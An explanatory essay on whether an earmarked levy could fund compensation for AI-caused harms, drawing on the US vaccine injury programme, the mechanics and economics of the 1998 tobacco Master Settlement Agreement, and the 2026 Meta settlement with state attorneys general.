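# Earmarked levies as a compensation fund for AI-caused harms, and the limits of the tobacco-settlement analogy

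## What earmarked levies and compensation funds are

Governments tax some products, especially tobacco and alcohol, more heavily than others, and sometimes spend the proceeds on the damage those products do. Such a tax is an *excise*, a tax on one kind of product or activity, which the law usually sets as a fixed sum per unit sold or as a percentage of the price. For example, the US federal excise on cigarettes is about $1.01 per pack of twenty, according to *What are the major federal excise taxes*, a briefing by the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. A *levy* is any compulsory charge on an industry or its products, whether the law calls it a tax, a fee or a contribution. The levy's *base* is what is charged, such as packs, litres or revenue.

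*Earmarking* means reserving a levy's revenue by law for a named purpose. Since 1956, for example, Congress has reserved the federal gasoline tax for transport through the Highway Trust Fund. Earmarking has spread since then, and *Federal Excise Taxes* (Cilluffo, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, found that 66% of federal excise revenue went to trust funds in the 2020 fiscal year. The federal tobacco tax instead goes into the general fund, where Congress can spend it on anything, so the law does not reserve it for repairing the harm smoking causes.

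A *compensation fund* is a pool of money that pays people who meet set criteria, without a court judgment against a particular wrongdoer. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has covered vaccinations in the United States since October 1988, combines such a fund with an earmarked excise tax. According to *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, published by HRSA, the federal health agency in charge, a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents goes into a trust fund that pays people injured by the vaccines. The tax on a dose against three diseases is therefore $2.25.

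The programme is also *no-fault*, meaning that it pays for a harm whether or not anyone behaved wrongly. DICP, the federal office that runs it, calls it a "no-fault alternative to the traditional tort system" (tort law covers lawsuits over injury). A court still makes the final decision on each petition, but the claimant's opponent is the Department of Health and Human Services, and the claimant does not have to show that a manufacturer was careless. DICP lists an adequate supply of vaccines and stable prices among the programme's purposes, so it is meant to support the vaccine market as well as compensate the injured.

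### Pricing a harm and paying for it

A levy can discourage a harmful activity by making it more expensive, and it can raise money to repair the harm. Public debate tends to conflate these two purposes, though the reasoning behind them is different.

The case for discouragement goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that market prices leave out some of the costs of what people make and buy. Smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' air, for example, and the factory's customers pay nothing for that. Economists now call such a cost an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains that the remedy is a tax equal to the outside cost of one more unit, so that whoever decides to make or buy the unit has to take that cost into account. The tax can still work if the company passes it on to customers, because higher prices reduce demand. The argument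 does not require the government to give the money to the neighbours. Faivre and Cen point out that, for AI too, tax revenue does not reach the people an activity harms, or pay for oversight, unless the statute earmarks it.

In a textbook case, one levy can nonetheless do both jobs. Suppose each unit of a product does $2 of harm, and a $2 levy cuts yearly sales from 100 million units to 80 million. The levy then raises $160 million a year, which equals the harm done by the remaining sales.

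That balance depends on conditions that real products seldom meet. Someone has to know the harm per unit, and Cilluffo notes that estimates even for alcohol and tobacco are controversial. Studies from before the 1998 settlement between the states and the cigarette makers suggested that cigarette taxes exceeded the net cost smokers impose on others, while alcohol taxes may have fallen short of it. The harm also has to appear in the year of the sale. If it appears ten years later and the levy is new, the fund has to pay for harm from 100 million units sold before it began while collecting on only 80 million. The better the levy discourages sales, the wider that gap. York gives the general rule in *Excise Taxes*, a chapter for the Tax Foundation, that the more successful such a tax is at discouraging behaviour, the less revenue it raises.

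How fast a levy's revenue falls depends on how easily buyers and sellers can avoid it. Cilluffo cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a 1% rise in the price of cigarettes reduces demand by 0.3% to 0.7%. If the federal tax on an $8 pack rises by 80 cents and the customer pays the whole increase, the price rises by 10%, sales fall by roughly 3% to 7%, and the Treasury still collects about 70% more than before. Because demand responds so weakly to price, tobacco taxes are unusually good at raising money. Even so, revenue falls over time if Congress leaves the rate unchanged, as it did after the 2009 increase. Federal tobacco revenue was $11.3 billion in 2022, according to the Tax Policy Center, and about $9 billion in 2024, according to York.

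Soft drink makers avoided a levy much faster. In 2016 the British government announced a levy on sugary drinks, to start in April 2018, and expected it to raise £520 million in its first year. Manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks before the levy began. A year before the start, the forecast had fallen to £380 million, according to the trade magazine FoodBev, and a month before, to £240 million, according to BeverageDaily's *Shortfall in soft drinks levy attributed to ‘aggressive’ reformulation* (2018). About £105 million of the drop came from a data correction rather than from reformulation, because the earlier data had overstated how much people drank in pubs, restaurants and cafes, FoodBev reported.

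Ministers had presented the levy as paying for school sport, and they kept the spending promise anyway, the Guernsey Press (2018) reported, citing the government's fiscal watchdog. A Treasury spokesman called the lower sugar content good news because the levy was "about changing behaviour". A finance ministry can take that view because other taxes cover the shortfall. A fund that relied only on its levy would have had less than half of what it had planned to pay out. The government has also had to extend the levy to drinks that escaped it. The threshold will fall from 5 to 4.5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres in January 2028, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

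### Where the money can go

An earmark does not determine who receives the money. The vaccine programme pays identified victims, which requires a rule for who counts as a victim and staff to check every claim against it. This is slow and costly, but the money reaches the people who were hurt.

A levy can instead reimburse public budgets. Under the 1998 tobacco settlement, the cigarette companies agreed to pay states over $200 billion (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). A smoker with lung cancer cannot apply for a share. Reimbursement requires much less evidence than individual payment, because a government can estimate what a product adds to its total costs without knowing which patients fell ill because of it.

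The money can also buy services or monitoring for a whole population. The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) proposes spending money from technology settlements on consumer education, digital literacy, independent research and investigators. Penalties such as the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 go into general treasuries, and that one did little to change the company's conduct. The paper argues that delusions fed by chatbots, bullying with faked images and a decline in children's literacy look more like a public health crisis than a series of separate injuries. Faivre and Cen suggest something narrower, a database of mental health incidents involving chatbots, which a tax on data centres' water or energy use could finance. Schemes like these need no list of victims,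 but they provide nothing specific for a family that has already lost someone.

Most of the AI levies that politicians and executives discussed in 2026 are meant chiefly to address job losses and the resulting loss of income tax, not to compensate people harmed by AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a federal tax of 3% on revenue from the use of AI models, which the government would redistribute. Fortune (2026) reported that Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm would accept a 10% tax on its use of tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes. A compensation fund could draw on the same tax base, but compensation would be a separate use of the money.

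### What a damages claim requires

People who suffer harm can already sue for compensation. In the United States and other common-law countries, a claimant who alleges negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury is a loss the law will compensate. If the claim is about a defective product, the claimant can often prove the defect instead of negligence. Each element must be shown to be more likely true than not. The claimant must prove every element to recover anything, but then recovers the full loss.

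The rules work well for a car crash, where one driver hits one pedestrian at a known time and place, but poorly for harm that is diffuse or delayed. If a product costs ten million people $20 each, the damage is $200 million, but none of them has reason to hire a lawyer. A class action, in which one suit stands for many people, helps only if their losses are similar enough to try together. By the time delayed harm appears, the records may be gone, the company may have closed, and the legal deadline for suing may have passed.

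When a harm has many possible causes, it is hard to prove what caused any one case. If a product raises the number of cases of an illness among its users from 100 a year to 130, it has caused 30 illnesses, and a statistician can show this. But each of the 130 patients has only a 23% chance of being among the 30, and the court requires more than 50%. Without further evidence to tell the cases apart, all 130 lose, and the company pays nothing for the 30 illnesses it caused.

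Many of the harms people attribute to AI have one or more of these features. Faivre and Cen give the example of artists and writers whose work was used to train a model, where nobody can easily measure how much of a given person's work a system uses or what the person loses as a result. Figures on redress are consistent with this. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI failures and controversies, and found that about 15% involved any form of remedy and 6% mentioned compensation. The counts are rough, since a language model did most of the coding and matched human judgments about what action had followed an incident 87% of the time. The repository also draws mainly on news reports, which miss private settlements and less publicized harms. A missing payment does not prove the law failed, because some of the incidents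 may have given nobody grounds to sue.

A compensation fund avoids these obstacles by removing or relaxing elements of the claim. A no-fault rule removes the questions of duty and carelessness. For causation, the vaccine programme uses a table of vaccines, injuries and time periods. If a listed injury follows within the listed period, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless evidence points to something else, as the American Action Forum, a think tank, explains; a claimant with an unlisted injury has to prove causation. This approach works only if someone can write the table. That is possible for vaccines because the date of the dose is on record, the product is the same for everyone, and researchers can compare people who received it with people who did not.

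### Why people compare AI companies with tobacco

The comparison with tobacco comes from litigation. According to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, the states beat the cigarette makers by showing that the industry had known the risks, suppressed the evidence and sold its product as safe. Plaintiffs now similarly allege that AI firms knew of harm, gave weak warnings and used reassuring marketing. Lawsuits against social media companies connect the two. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found many echoes of the Meta claims in those suits. Shahid, whose organisation Tech Justice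 Law is also suing OpenAI, thinks cigarettes are a poor match even for social media, because a platform's algorithms keep changing and use data about the user. In any case, the comparison is about corporate conduct, while a compensation fund depends on other things, such as being able to count the units sold and knowing broadly what harm they do, as is possible with cigarettes.

Whether a levy on AI products could pay for health care, redress or monitoring, as tobacco money can, depends on what the levy is charged on, where the money goes, who qualifies for it, how the fund stays solvent, and what happens to the right to sue.

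## How the US tobacco settlement raises its money

Cigarette makers pay US states each year under the Master Settlement Agreement, a contract that the four largest makers signed in 1998 with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The payments work much like a tax per pack, although the states obtained them by suing and no legislature set the rate.

### The states' claim

Smokers had been suing cigarette companies since the 1950s and losing. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) describes two waves of these lawsuits, from 1954 to 1965 and from 1983 to 1992. The companies refused to settle and spent millions to win each case, which discouraged other smokers from suing. Health warnings on every pack from the mid-1960s also let the companies argue that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk.

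In May 1994 Mississippi tried a different claim, suing for the money it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The companies could not easily argue that a state had accepted the risk of smoking, because it had not chosen to smoke. Minnesota sued that August together with its largest private insurer, and by the summer of 1997 forty states had sued, according to *Tobacco* (Hering, 2018), a chapter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The states also alleged fraud and a conspiracy to keep safer cigarettes off the market.

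Suing as the payer also made causation easier to prove. In the earlier example of a product that raised yearly illnesses from 100 to 130, no patient could win alone. An insurer that paid for all 130 treatments would have to prove only that 30 of them were extra, which it could do with statistics. A 1994 Florida statute took this approach, letting the state recover a whole group's medical costs on statistical evidence without proving causation in each case, Bulow and Klemperer explain. It also barred the argument that smokers had accepted the risk and let courts divide damages among the makers by market share, regardless of which brands the patients had smoked.

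The size of the bill depends on what one counts. The states claimed the cost of treatment. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that smokers saved society money by dying younger, and that most estimates of smoking deaths relied on studies of people who had smoked much stronger cigarettes. No final judgment tested these arguments, because every state eventually settled, while the companies denied the allegations.

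The companies also had strong reasons to settle. In July 1995, documents stolen from Brown and Williamson by a paralegal appeared on the web, indicating that the industry had hidden what it knew about smoking and health. Liggett, the smallest of the five main cigarette makers, settled with five states in March 1996 and handed over more documents. A year later, investors expected lawsuits to consume nearly all the value of R.J. Reynolds's US cigarette business. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that the stock market valued the business at about $1 billion, less than it earned in a year.

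### The 1997 proposal and the 1998 agreement

The two sides reached a national deal twice, and only the later one took effect. In June 1997 they proposed that the companies pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, mostly through a charge of 35 cents a pack that would rise to 62 cents. In return, the companies would be protected from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct. Only Congress could grant that protection or impose the charge on companies that had not signed. According to Hering, a Senate bill led by John McCain raised the payments to $516 billion and dropped the protection. The companies campaigned against the bill, and it failed in June 1998.

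The November 1998 agreement was smaller and settled only the states' own claims. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas did not join because they had already settled separately. The original signatories were Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown and Williamson, and Lorillard. Mergers have since reduced these four companies to two. More than 40 smaller manufacturers joined the agreement later.

### One year's payment

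The companies pay each April, based on the previous year's sales. The *Master Settlement Agreement* sets a base amount for each year, which started at $4.5 billion in 2000 and has been $9 billion since 2018. Two adjustments account for most of the difference between the base amount and what the companies actually pay.

The base amount rises each year by 3% or by the increase in consumer prices, whichever is greater, and the increases compound. The California Attorney General's *Tobacco Manufacturers* page reproduces the formula. By the 2026 payment, the increases had added 144.4% to the base amount, according to NAAG's *Calculation of Inflation Adjustment Under MSA Exhibit C* (2026). Consumer prices rose by about 98% over the same period. The difference comes from the 3% minimum, which applied in 20 of the 27 years.

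The payment then falls as the original makers sell fewer cigarettes than they did in 1997. They shipped 109.9 billion in 2025, according to NAAG's *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999 2025* (2026). Bulow and Klemperer's sales figures for the four companies in 1997 add up to about 471 billion, and the Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research's *Tobacco Settlement Payments to Florida* uses almost the same number for that state's separate settlement. Shipments have therefore fallen to about 23% of their 1997 level. If the payment falls in proportion, which is approximately how the formula works, the 2026 calculation looks like this:

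| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base amount | set by the contract | $9.00 billion |
| Inflation | $9.00 billion × 2.444 | $22.00 billion |
| Fewer cigarettes | $22.00 billion × 109.9 ÷ 471 | about $5.13 billion |
| Actual payment to the states | | $5.07 billion |

The close match is partly luck, because the table leaves out several smaller adjustments. Deductions for the four states that settled separately, and for sales lost to companies outside the agreement, lower the payment. Contributions from manufacturers that joined later raise it. *MSA Tobacco Payments and the Non-Participating Manufacturer (NPM) Settlement* (Jones, 2025), a presentation for Kentucky's budget forecasters, describes a clause that also raises the payment, by softening the cut for falling sales if the companies' profits exceed their inflation-adjusted 1996 level.

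By 21 April 2026 the states and territories in the agreement had received $176.4 billion in total, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026). The 2026 payment was the smallest since the first, in 1999. Falling sales have taken more off the payments than inflation has added. Inflation has not closed the gap, although an older fact sheet from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, described it as catching up. The two adjustments together left about 81% of the base amount in 2016 and 57% in 2026. Shipments have fallen by 9% to 12% a year since 2021, too fast for a 3% inflation increase to offset.

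The companies divide the bill by their share of that year's sales, so each in effect pays a fixed charge per cigarette. In 2026 the charge was $22 billion divided by 471 billion cigarettes, or about 93 cents for a pack of twenty, nearly as much as the federal excise tax of $1.01 a pack. A company that sells nothing in one year owes nothing the next, even if its old cigarettes are still making people ill. The payments therefore depend on current sales, although the claim arose from earlier smoking.

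### Companies outside the agreement

If only some sellers pay a charge like this, the rest can undercut them on price. In 1997 more than a hundred tiny firms together held about 0.1% of the market, and by 1998 their share had grown to an estimated 1.1%. The agreement guards against such undercutting mainly by putting the states' own money at risk.

When the participating manufacturers' combined market share drops more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, their annual payment can fall by 3% for each additional point lost. Once that additional loss passes 16⅔ points, each further point reduces the payment by much less. These manufacturers held almost the whole market in 1997 and about 91.6% in 2003, according to NAAG's *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023). After the two-point allowance, that is a loss of about six points, which would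 reduce that year's payment by nearly a fifth.

The reduction applies only if the original makers ship fewer cigarettes than in 1997 and independent economists find that the settlement contributed significantly to their loss of market share. In *NPM Adjustment & Model Statute*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids hoped and expected that shipments would stay below the 1997 level every year, and they have.

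A state can escape the reduction by passing and diligently enforcing a law that removes the cost advantage of companies outside the agreement. Its share of the cut then moves to the states that have not done so, which can lose their entire payments. A state that passes the agreement's model law and has it struck down in court can lose at most 65% of its payment. An analysis before the Alaska Legislature (1999) warned that failing to pass the law could cost the state up to 65% of its allotment. The real risk was greater, because the agreement applies that limit only to states whose law has been struck down.

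Under the model law, a cigarette company outside the settlement must either join it or put money into escrow for each cigarette it sells in the state. The money stays there for 25 years while the company collects the interest, and it goes back to the company if no state wins or settles a claim against it in that time. The company makes the deposit before anyone has sued it or shown that it did wrong. The law requires this because a new company selling cheap cigarettes could otherwise take its profits and disappear before its customers fell ill.

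Hering explains a loophole in the original version. A company could reclaim any part of its deposit in a state that exceeded that state's share of what the company would have paid nationwide as a member. Missouri's share of the settlement is slightly over 2%, so a company that sold almost all its cigarettes there could get back nearly 98% of its deposit. All but one state have closed the loophole. Many of the companies were also foreign and hard to sue, so states drew up lists of approved brands and barred wholesalers from putting tax stamps on any others.

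Companies that joined the agreement later also have an advantage if they signed within 60 days, because they pay only on market share above their 1998 level or 125% of their 1997 level, whichever is greater. Such an exemption can be very valuable because the charge raises prices across the market, and an exempt company can raise its own prices without paying the charge. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that the exemption proposed for Liggett in 1997 and 1998 would have brought it more than $400 million a year in pre-tax profit, when the whole company had been worth about $100 million.

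States and companies have argued for years over what "diligently" means, because the agreement does not define it. Missouri, one of six states involved in arbitration over sales in 2003, received $42 million in April 2014, compared with $135 million a year earlier, plus $24 million under a separate agreement. By September 2025, 38 states and territories had settled their disputes with the companies, according to Jones. Washington state settled in stages, for $277 million in April 2025 and later for about $66 million from Philip Morris, as Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal* reported. That deal covers obligations only up to 2015, and arbitration over later years continues.

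The protection against outsiders has only partly worked. The original makers' market share fell from about 98% in 1997 to roughly 69% in 2025, according to NAAG's shipment figures. Some of the lost share went to companies that later joined the settlement and also pay.

### An excise under another name

The economists Bulow and Klemperer argued that the 1997 proposal amounted to a tax increase that the companies accepted in exchange for protection from lawsuits. They estimated that it would cost the companies about $1 billion a year in profit and bring governments about $13 billion a year.

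A pack of cigarettes sold for about $2, of which 33 cents was the maker's profit. Americans bought about 24 billion packs a year, so the industry made roughly $8 billion in annual profit. A charge of 62 cents would raise the price by 31% if smokers paid all of it. With a demand elasticity of −0.4, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 0.4%, sales would fall by about 12%. The makers would still earn 33 cents on each remaining pack, so their profit would also fall by about 12%, or $1 billion. Governments would collect 62 cents on about 21 billion packs, or $13 billion.

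Bulow and Klemperer say the most important assumption in their estimate is the pass-through, the share of a charge that reaches customers as higher prices. They used a standard model called Cournot competition, in which each company decides how much to sell. In this model the pass-through is N ÷ (N − 1 + r), where N is the number of companies and r is how steeply the income from an extra sale falls as the industry sells more, divided by how steeply the price falls. If each extra cent on the price cuts sales by the same percentage, r equals 1 and the companies pass on the whole charge. If demand follows a straight line, r equals 2, and four companies pass on 80%.

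At 80% pass-through, the companies would absorb about 12 of their 33 cents of profit per pack, and the yearly loss would be about $3.5 billion instead of $1 billion. At 110%, profits would probably rise. Bulow and Klemperer cite studies finding that retailers passed on slightly more than 100% of state cigarette taxes, which supports their assumption. Wholesale prices also rose when the companies began settling with individual states, from about $1.00 a pack for premium brands in March 1997 to $1.25 in August 1998. Smokers across the country paid the increase, though only four states had settlements.

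The companies could benefit from a charge on their own product because the market had few sellers. Demand responded so weakly to price that a single company controlling the market would have charged between $4.34 and $6.67 a pack, according to the economists Bulow and Klemperer. Competition kept the price near $2, because a company that raised its price alone would lose customers to the other three. A uniform charge raised every company's price at once. Bulow and Klemperer therefore called the proposal collusive, and noted that the companies could not legally have agreed on such an increase among themselves. Opponents later challenged the 1998 agreement under antitrust law, but they lost every case decided by 2018.

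McCain's bill fixed the total charge for the early years and divided it among companies by market share, which would hurt the companies more and discourage smoking less than an ordinary tax per pack. If a company with a quarter of the market sells one extra pack to a new customer, its share of the total rises, but the charge on its existing sales falls slightly because the fixed total now covers more packs. The extra pack therefore adds only three quarters of the average charge to the company's costs. In the model, four companies facing a charge of $1.10 a pack would raise prices by only 82.5 cents and lose five sixths of their profit per pack. The 1998 agreement avoids most of this problem because its total falls when sales fall.

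Under the agreement that took effect, the full base amount of $9 billion comes to about 38 cents a pack at the 1997 sales volume. By Bulow and Klemperer's method, the companies would then lose about $0.6 billion a year in profit while paying about $8.3 billion. This estimate assumes that rival sellers face the same charge, which was only partly true, as the original makers' loss of market share shows. NAAG's description of the payments fits the tax interpretation, since it lists "raising the cost of cigarettes" first among the ways the agreement reduces smoking.

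Bulow and Klemperer also explain why nobody called the payments a tax. Attorneys general wanted to announce a victory over the industry, and private lawyers could take a percentage of damages but perhaps not of a tax. Smokers, the supposed victims, would pay most of the cost. Congress's tax staff estimated that the McCain bill would raise federal taxes by about 9% for households with incomes under $30,000 and by less than 0.1% for those above $100,000.

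A flat charge per cigarette also gives companies no reason to make a less dangerous product. Bulow and Klemperer suggested adding amounts for tar and nicotine to the basic charge, but the 1998 agreement counts only cigarettes. The companies divided the first payment, of $2.4 billion, in proportion to their stock market value, which reflects their ability to pay but is a poor measure of the harm each had caused.

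### What each side gave up

The states released the companies from past and future claims for the cost of illness and death caused by smoking, so they cannot sue over later Medicaid spending, even if it is far higher than expected. Smokers kept their own claims, whereas the 1997 proposal would have ended class actions. The agreement pays smokers nothing directly, unlike Canada's tobacco settlement, which pays some smokers. State legislatures can spend the money on anything. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, state funding for tobacco prevention in the 2026 fiscal year equals 3.4% of what states collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes.

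The settlement also restricted marketing, which an ordinary tax would not have done. The companies agreed to stop targeting young people, using cartoons, advertising on billboards and public transport, and paying for their products to appear in films. They also gave up branded merchandise and the right to lobby against laws meant to limit youth smoking, and they closed the Tobacco Institute and two industry research bodies. NAAG points out that because the companies accepted these limits by contract, they cannot raise the constitutional objections they could raise against a law. Attorneys general have taken companies to court for breaking the limits and for defaulting on payments.

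These concessions probably cost the companies less than they seem to. Bulow and Klemperer argued that companies compete so hard for new smokers that they make little profit from them, so a joint limit on marketing would do shareholders little harm. The settlement's effect on smoking is hard to isolate. According to NAAG, American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and regular smoking among high school students fell from a peak of about 36% to 6%. Even the 62-cent charge in the 1997 proposal would have cut sales by only about 12%, so the higher price can explain only part of the decline.

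The agreement also required the companies to put the documents from the state suits and other smoking cases on a searchable website, at their own expense, until June 2010, and to add documents from new cases. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps the collection permanently. Anyone can therefore read evidence that a settlement before trial might otherwise have kept from the public.

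The companies also paid for a national foundation against youth smoking, now called the Truth Initiative. It received $25 million a year for ten years and another $1.45 billion for public education. The agreement provided for a further $300 million a year for public education from 2004, but only if the participating makers held at least 99.05% of the market, and their share was already well below that.

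### The states' stake in cigarette sales

A state that receives a share of a charge on each pack receives less money when people stop smoking. At a hearing of the North Dakota House Finance and Taxation Committee (1999), a representative asked whether the money would stop if virtually everyone quit, and Heidi Heitkamp, the state's attorney general, said that was right.

The loss now appears in state budgets. Colorado received $77.0 million in 2025, 7.2% less than the year before, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff forecast $65.2 million for 2028. States that sold bonds against future payments have less room to adjust. Octus' *Smoke Signals From Buckeye Tobacco April Payment Underscore Sectorwide Scarcity* reported that Ohio's tobacco bond authority has drawn on its reserves to meet its debts.

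However, states may also spend less on health care when smokers quit, and smoking still fell. The agreement more clearly gives states a financial reason to protect the market share of the companies they sued. If companies outside the agreement gain customers, a state that has failed to enforce its escrow law can lose money even when total smoking stays the same.

### What made the deal possible

Cigarettes are a single product sold in standard units that an auditor can count, so the parties could write a payment formula that still works after 27 years. Decades of research had also linked smoking to disease, and the harm was common enough to show up when researchers compared smokers with nonsmokers. Cigarettes changed over those decades, as Viscusi's objection about older, stronger brands shows, but smoking itself stayed basically the same, so studies of past smokers were still relevant to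 a claim in 1994.

The states could sue because Medicaid had paid to treat many smokers and had records of the cost. Without such a payer, the loss would have been spread over millions of people, each with a small or uncertain claim. The states could also threaten the companies with ruin, and the leaked documents made that threat more credible.

Four companies had nearly all the sales, so the settlement needed only a few signatures to cover the market. Newcomers faced high barriers, including a ban on television and radio advertising since 1971, smokers' brand loyalty and a shrinking market. Even so, the parties needed a special payment adjustment and laws in every participating state to keep companies that had not signed from undermining the settlement.

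Because cigarette demand responds weakly to price, the companies could raise the money without losing much profit. If the price elasticity of demand had been −1.5 instead of −0.4, the 62-cent charge in the 1997 proposal would have cut sales by almost half. Governments would have collected about $8 billion a year instead of $13 billion, and the companies would have lost nearly $4 billion in annual profit instead of $1 billion, even if they had passed the full charge on to smokers.

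## The tobacco template applied to social media and AI companies

The closest thing to a tobacco settlement for a digital product is the agreement that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, signed with 51 attorneys general in August 2026. Like the cigarette makers, Meta faced a coalition of states, settled without admitting liability, and agreed to yearly payments and limits on how it treats young customers. But Meta owes a fixed sum, whereas cigarette makers pay for each pack they sell.

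### What Meta agreed to pay

The states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had illegally collected data from children under 13, designed its platforms to drive excessive use and lied about their safety, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The trial opened in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first and asked for roughly $200 billion in penalties, as well as changes to the platforms, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Eight days later the parties filed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order, and the judge signed it the same day.

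The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join. Meta pays in ten yearly instalments. According to PPC Land, a digital advertising trade publication that took the amounts from the executed documents, each instalment has a guaranteed part of $1,165,662,174.56 and a contingent part of $502,402,600.77, which Meta owes only if named rivals accept equivalent duties.

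Press totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion because they include different payments. The instalments alone come to $16.7 billion. Most of the attorneys general also reached a $459 million settlement of unrelated claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion.

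| Part | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion | $11.66 billion |
| Cambridge Analytica claims | $0.46 billion | $12.12 billion |
| Ten contingent instalments | $5.02 billion | $17.14 billion |
| Texas | just over $1 billion | about $18 billion |

Connecticut's attorney general put the total at $17.1 billion, including the Cambridge Analytica money, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Meta (2026) announced "approximately $18 billion" and counted 52 attorneys general, including Texas's. *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reaches the same figure by combining the two deals.

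Some reports mix the two counts. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, gives $12.1 billion as guaranteed and $5.3 billion as held back, which total $17.4 billion, more than the $17.1 billion in the headline. The $5.3 billion appears in Meta's release, so it probably exceeds the $5.02 billion in the multistate agreement because it includes the Texas deal.

The contingent money depends on three companies, which PPC Land lists as Snap, TikTok and YouTube, although Meta and Calvert mention only the last two. A rival can meet the condition by signing binding duties equivalent to Meta's, by coming under a law that imposes them, or by adopting them voluntarily and passing an independent audit. It must also check users' ages at least as strictly as Meta does and accept at least five years of outside audits. According to Meta's release, TikTok and YouTube must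 also each match the contingent amount, which Calvert puts at about $5.3 billion per company. If the rivals do not meet the condition within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement in the third quarter of 2026. Its release puts the guaranteed payments at $12.7 billion, or $1.27 billion a year for ten years, which is worth roughly $10 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. The expense therefore suggests that Meta's accountants did not expect the company to pay the contingent part.

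### Which claims the settlement ended

The attorneys general gave up their states' claims over harm to minors. On the day of the settlement, ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reported that Meta still faced litigation elsewhere over young people's mental health. Families and school districts had brought many of those suits, some of them before the same federal judge. A child's claim for injury belongs to the child, so a state cannot normally sign it away. It is less clear whether an attorney general can give up a school district's claim, because states create school districts and state laws differ on the question.

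The settlement gives these plaintiffs little direct help. Meta admitted nothing, and under the agreement's terms its new limits set no standard of care in states that stayed out. So a family suing in Florida cannot easily argue that every careful platform would have had a two-hour limit.

New Mexico went to judgment instead of settling and won a $567 million abatement order that also caps use at 90 hours a month, PPC Land reports. Abatement is money to repair a continuing public harm, so it is closer than a penalty to the reimbursement the tobacco states sought. The award is about $270 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents, compared with about $38 for each of California's 39 million from that state's guaranteed $1.5 billion share of the multistate settlement. New Mexico also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a data privacy case, more than all the other states together could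 receive from the settlement.

These awards support the complaint by Florida's attorney general, who is still suing, that the other states settled for "peanuts". But an appeals court can reduce or overturn a judgment, while the states that settled have a payment schedule and enforceable product changes. They also avoided the risk of losing at trial, which Florida still faces.

### A fixed bill instead of a charge per unit

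A guaranteed instalment of $1.17 billion is small for Meta, at about 0.5% of its yearly advertising revenue. That revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $237 billion at a yearly rate. Including the contingent part raises the share to 0.7%. By comparison, the full base payment in the tobacco settlement was about 38 cents on a pack that sold for about $2, or 19% of the price.

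The comparison somewhat understates Meta's burden, because its revenue is worldwide while the settlement covers only part of the United States. If two fifths of the revenue were American, the guaranteed instalment would still be only 1.2% of the American portion. It would be better to compare the payments with what Meta earns from American teenagers, since the states' claims concern them. That sum is much smaller, and the payments could be a substantial share of it.

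The form of the payment matters more than its size. The tobacco charge makes each pack more expensive and so discourages smoking, but Meta owes the same amount however much time teenagers spend on Instagram. The settlement gives Meta no reason to raise its advertising prices, and users pay nothing for the apps. Shareholders therefore probably bear the cost, whereas smokers paid most of the cost of the tobacco settlement.

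Meta's instalments are also equal and end after ten years, while the tobacco payments rise with inflation and have no end date. If prices rise by 3% a year, the tenth instalment will be worth about 77% of the first. The schedule is also a weak source of money for harm that appears years after exposure, because a teenager who develops an illness in 2040 will do so after the last payment.

Tax deductions may lower the cost further. The agreement requires the states to identify at least half of the money as compensatory restitution on a federal tax form. Companies can deduct restitution from taxable income if they meet certain conditions, but they generally cannot deduct penalties. If Meta deducts half of the guaranteed instalments at the 21% federal rate, it will save about $1.2 billion over the ten years.

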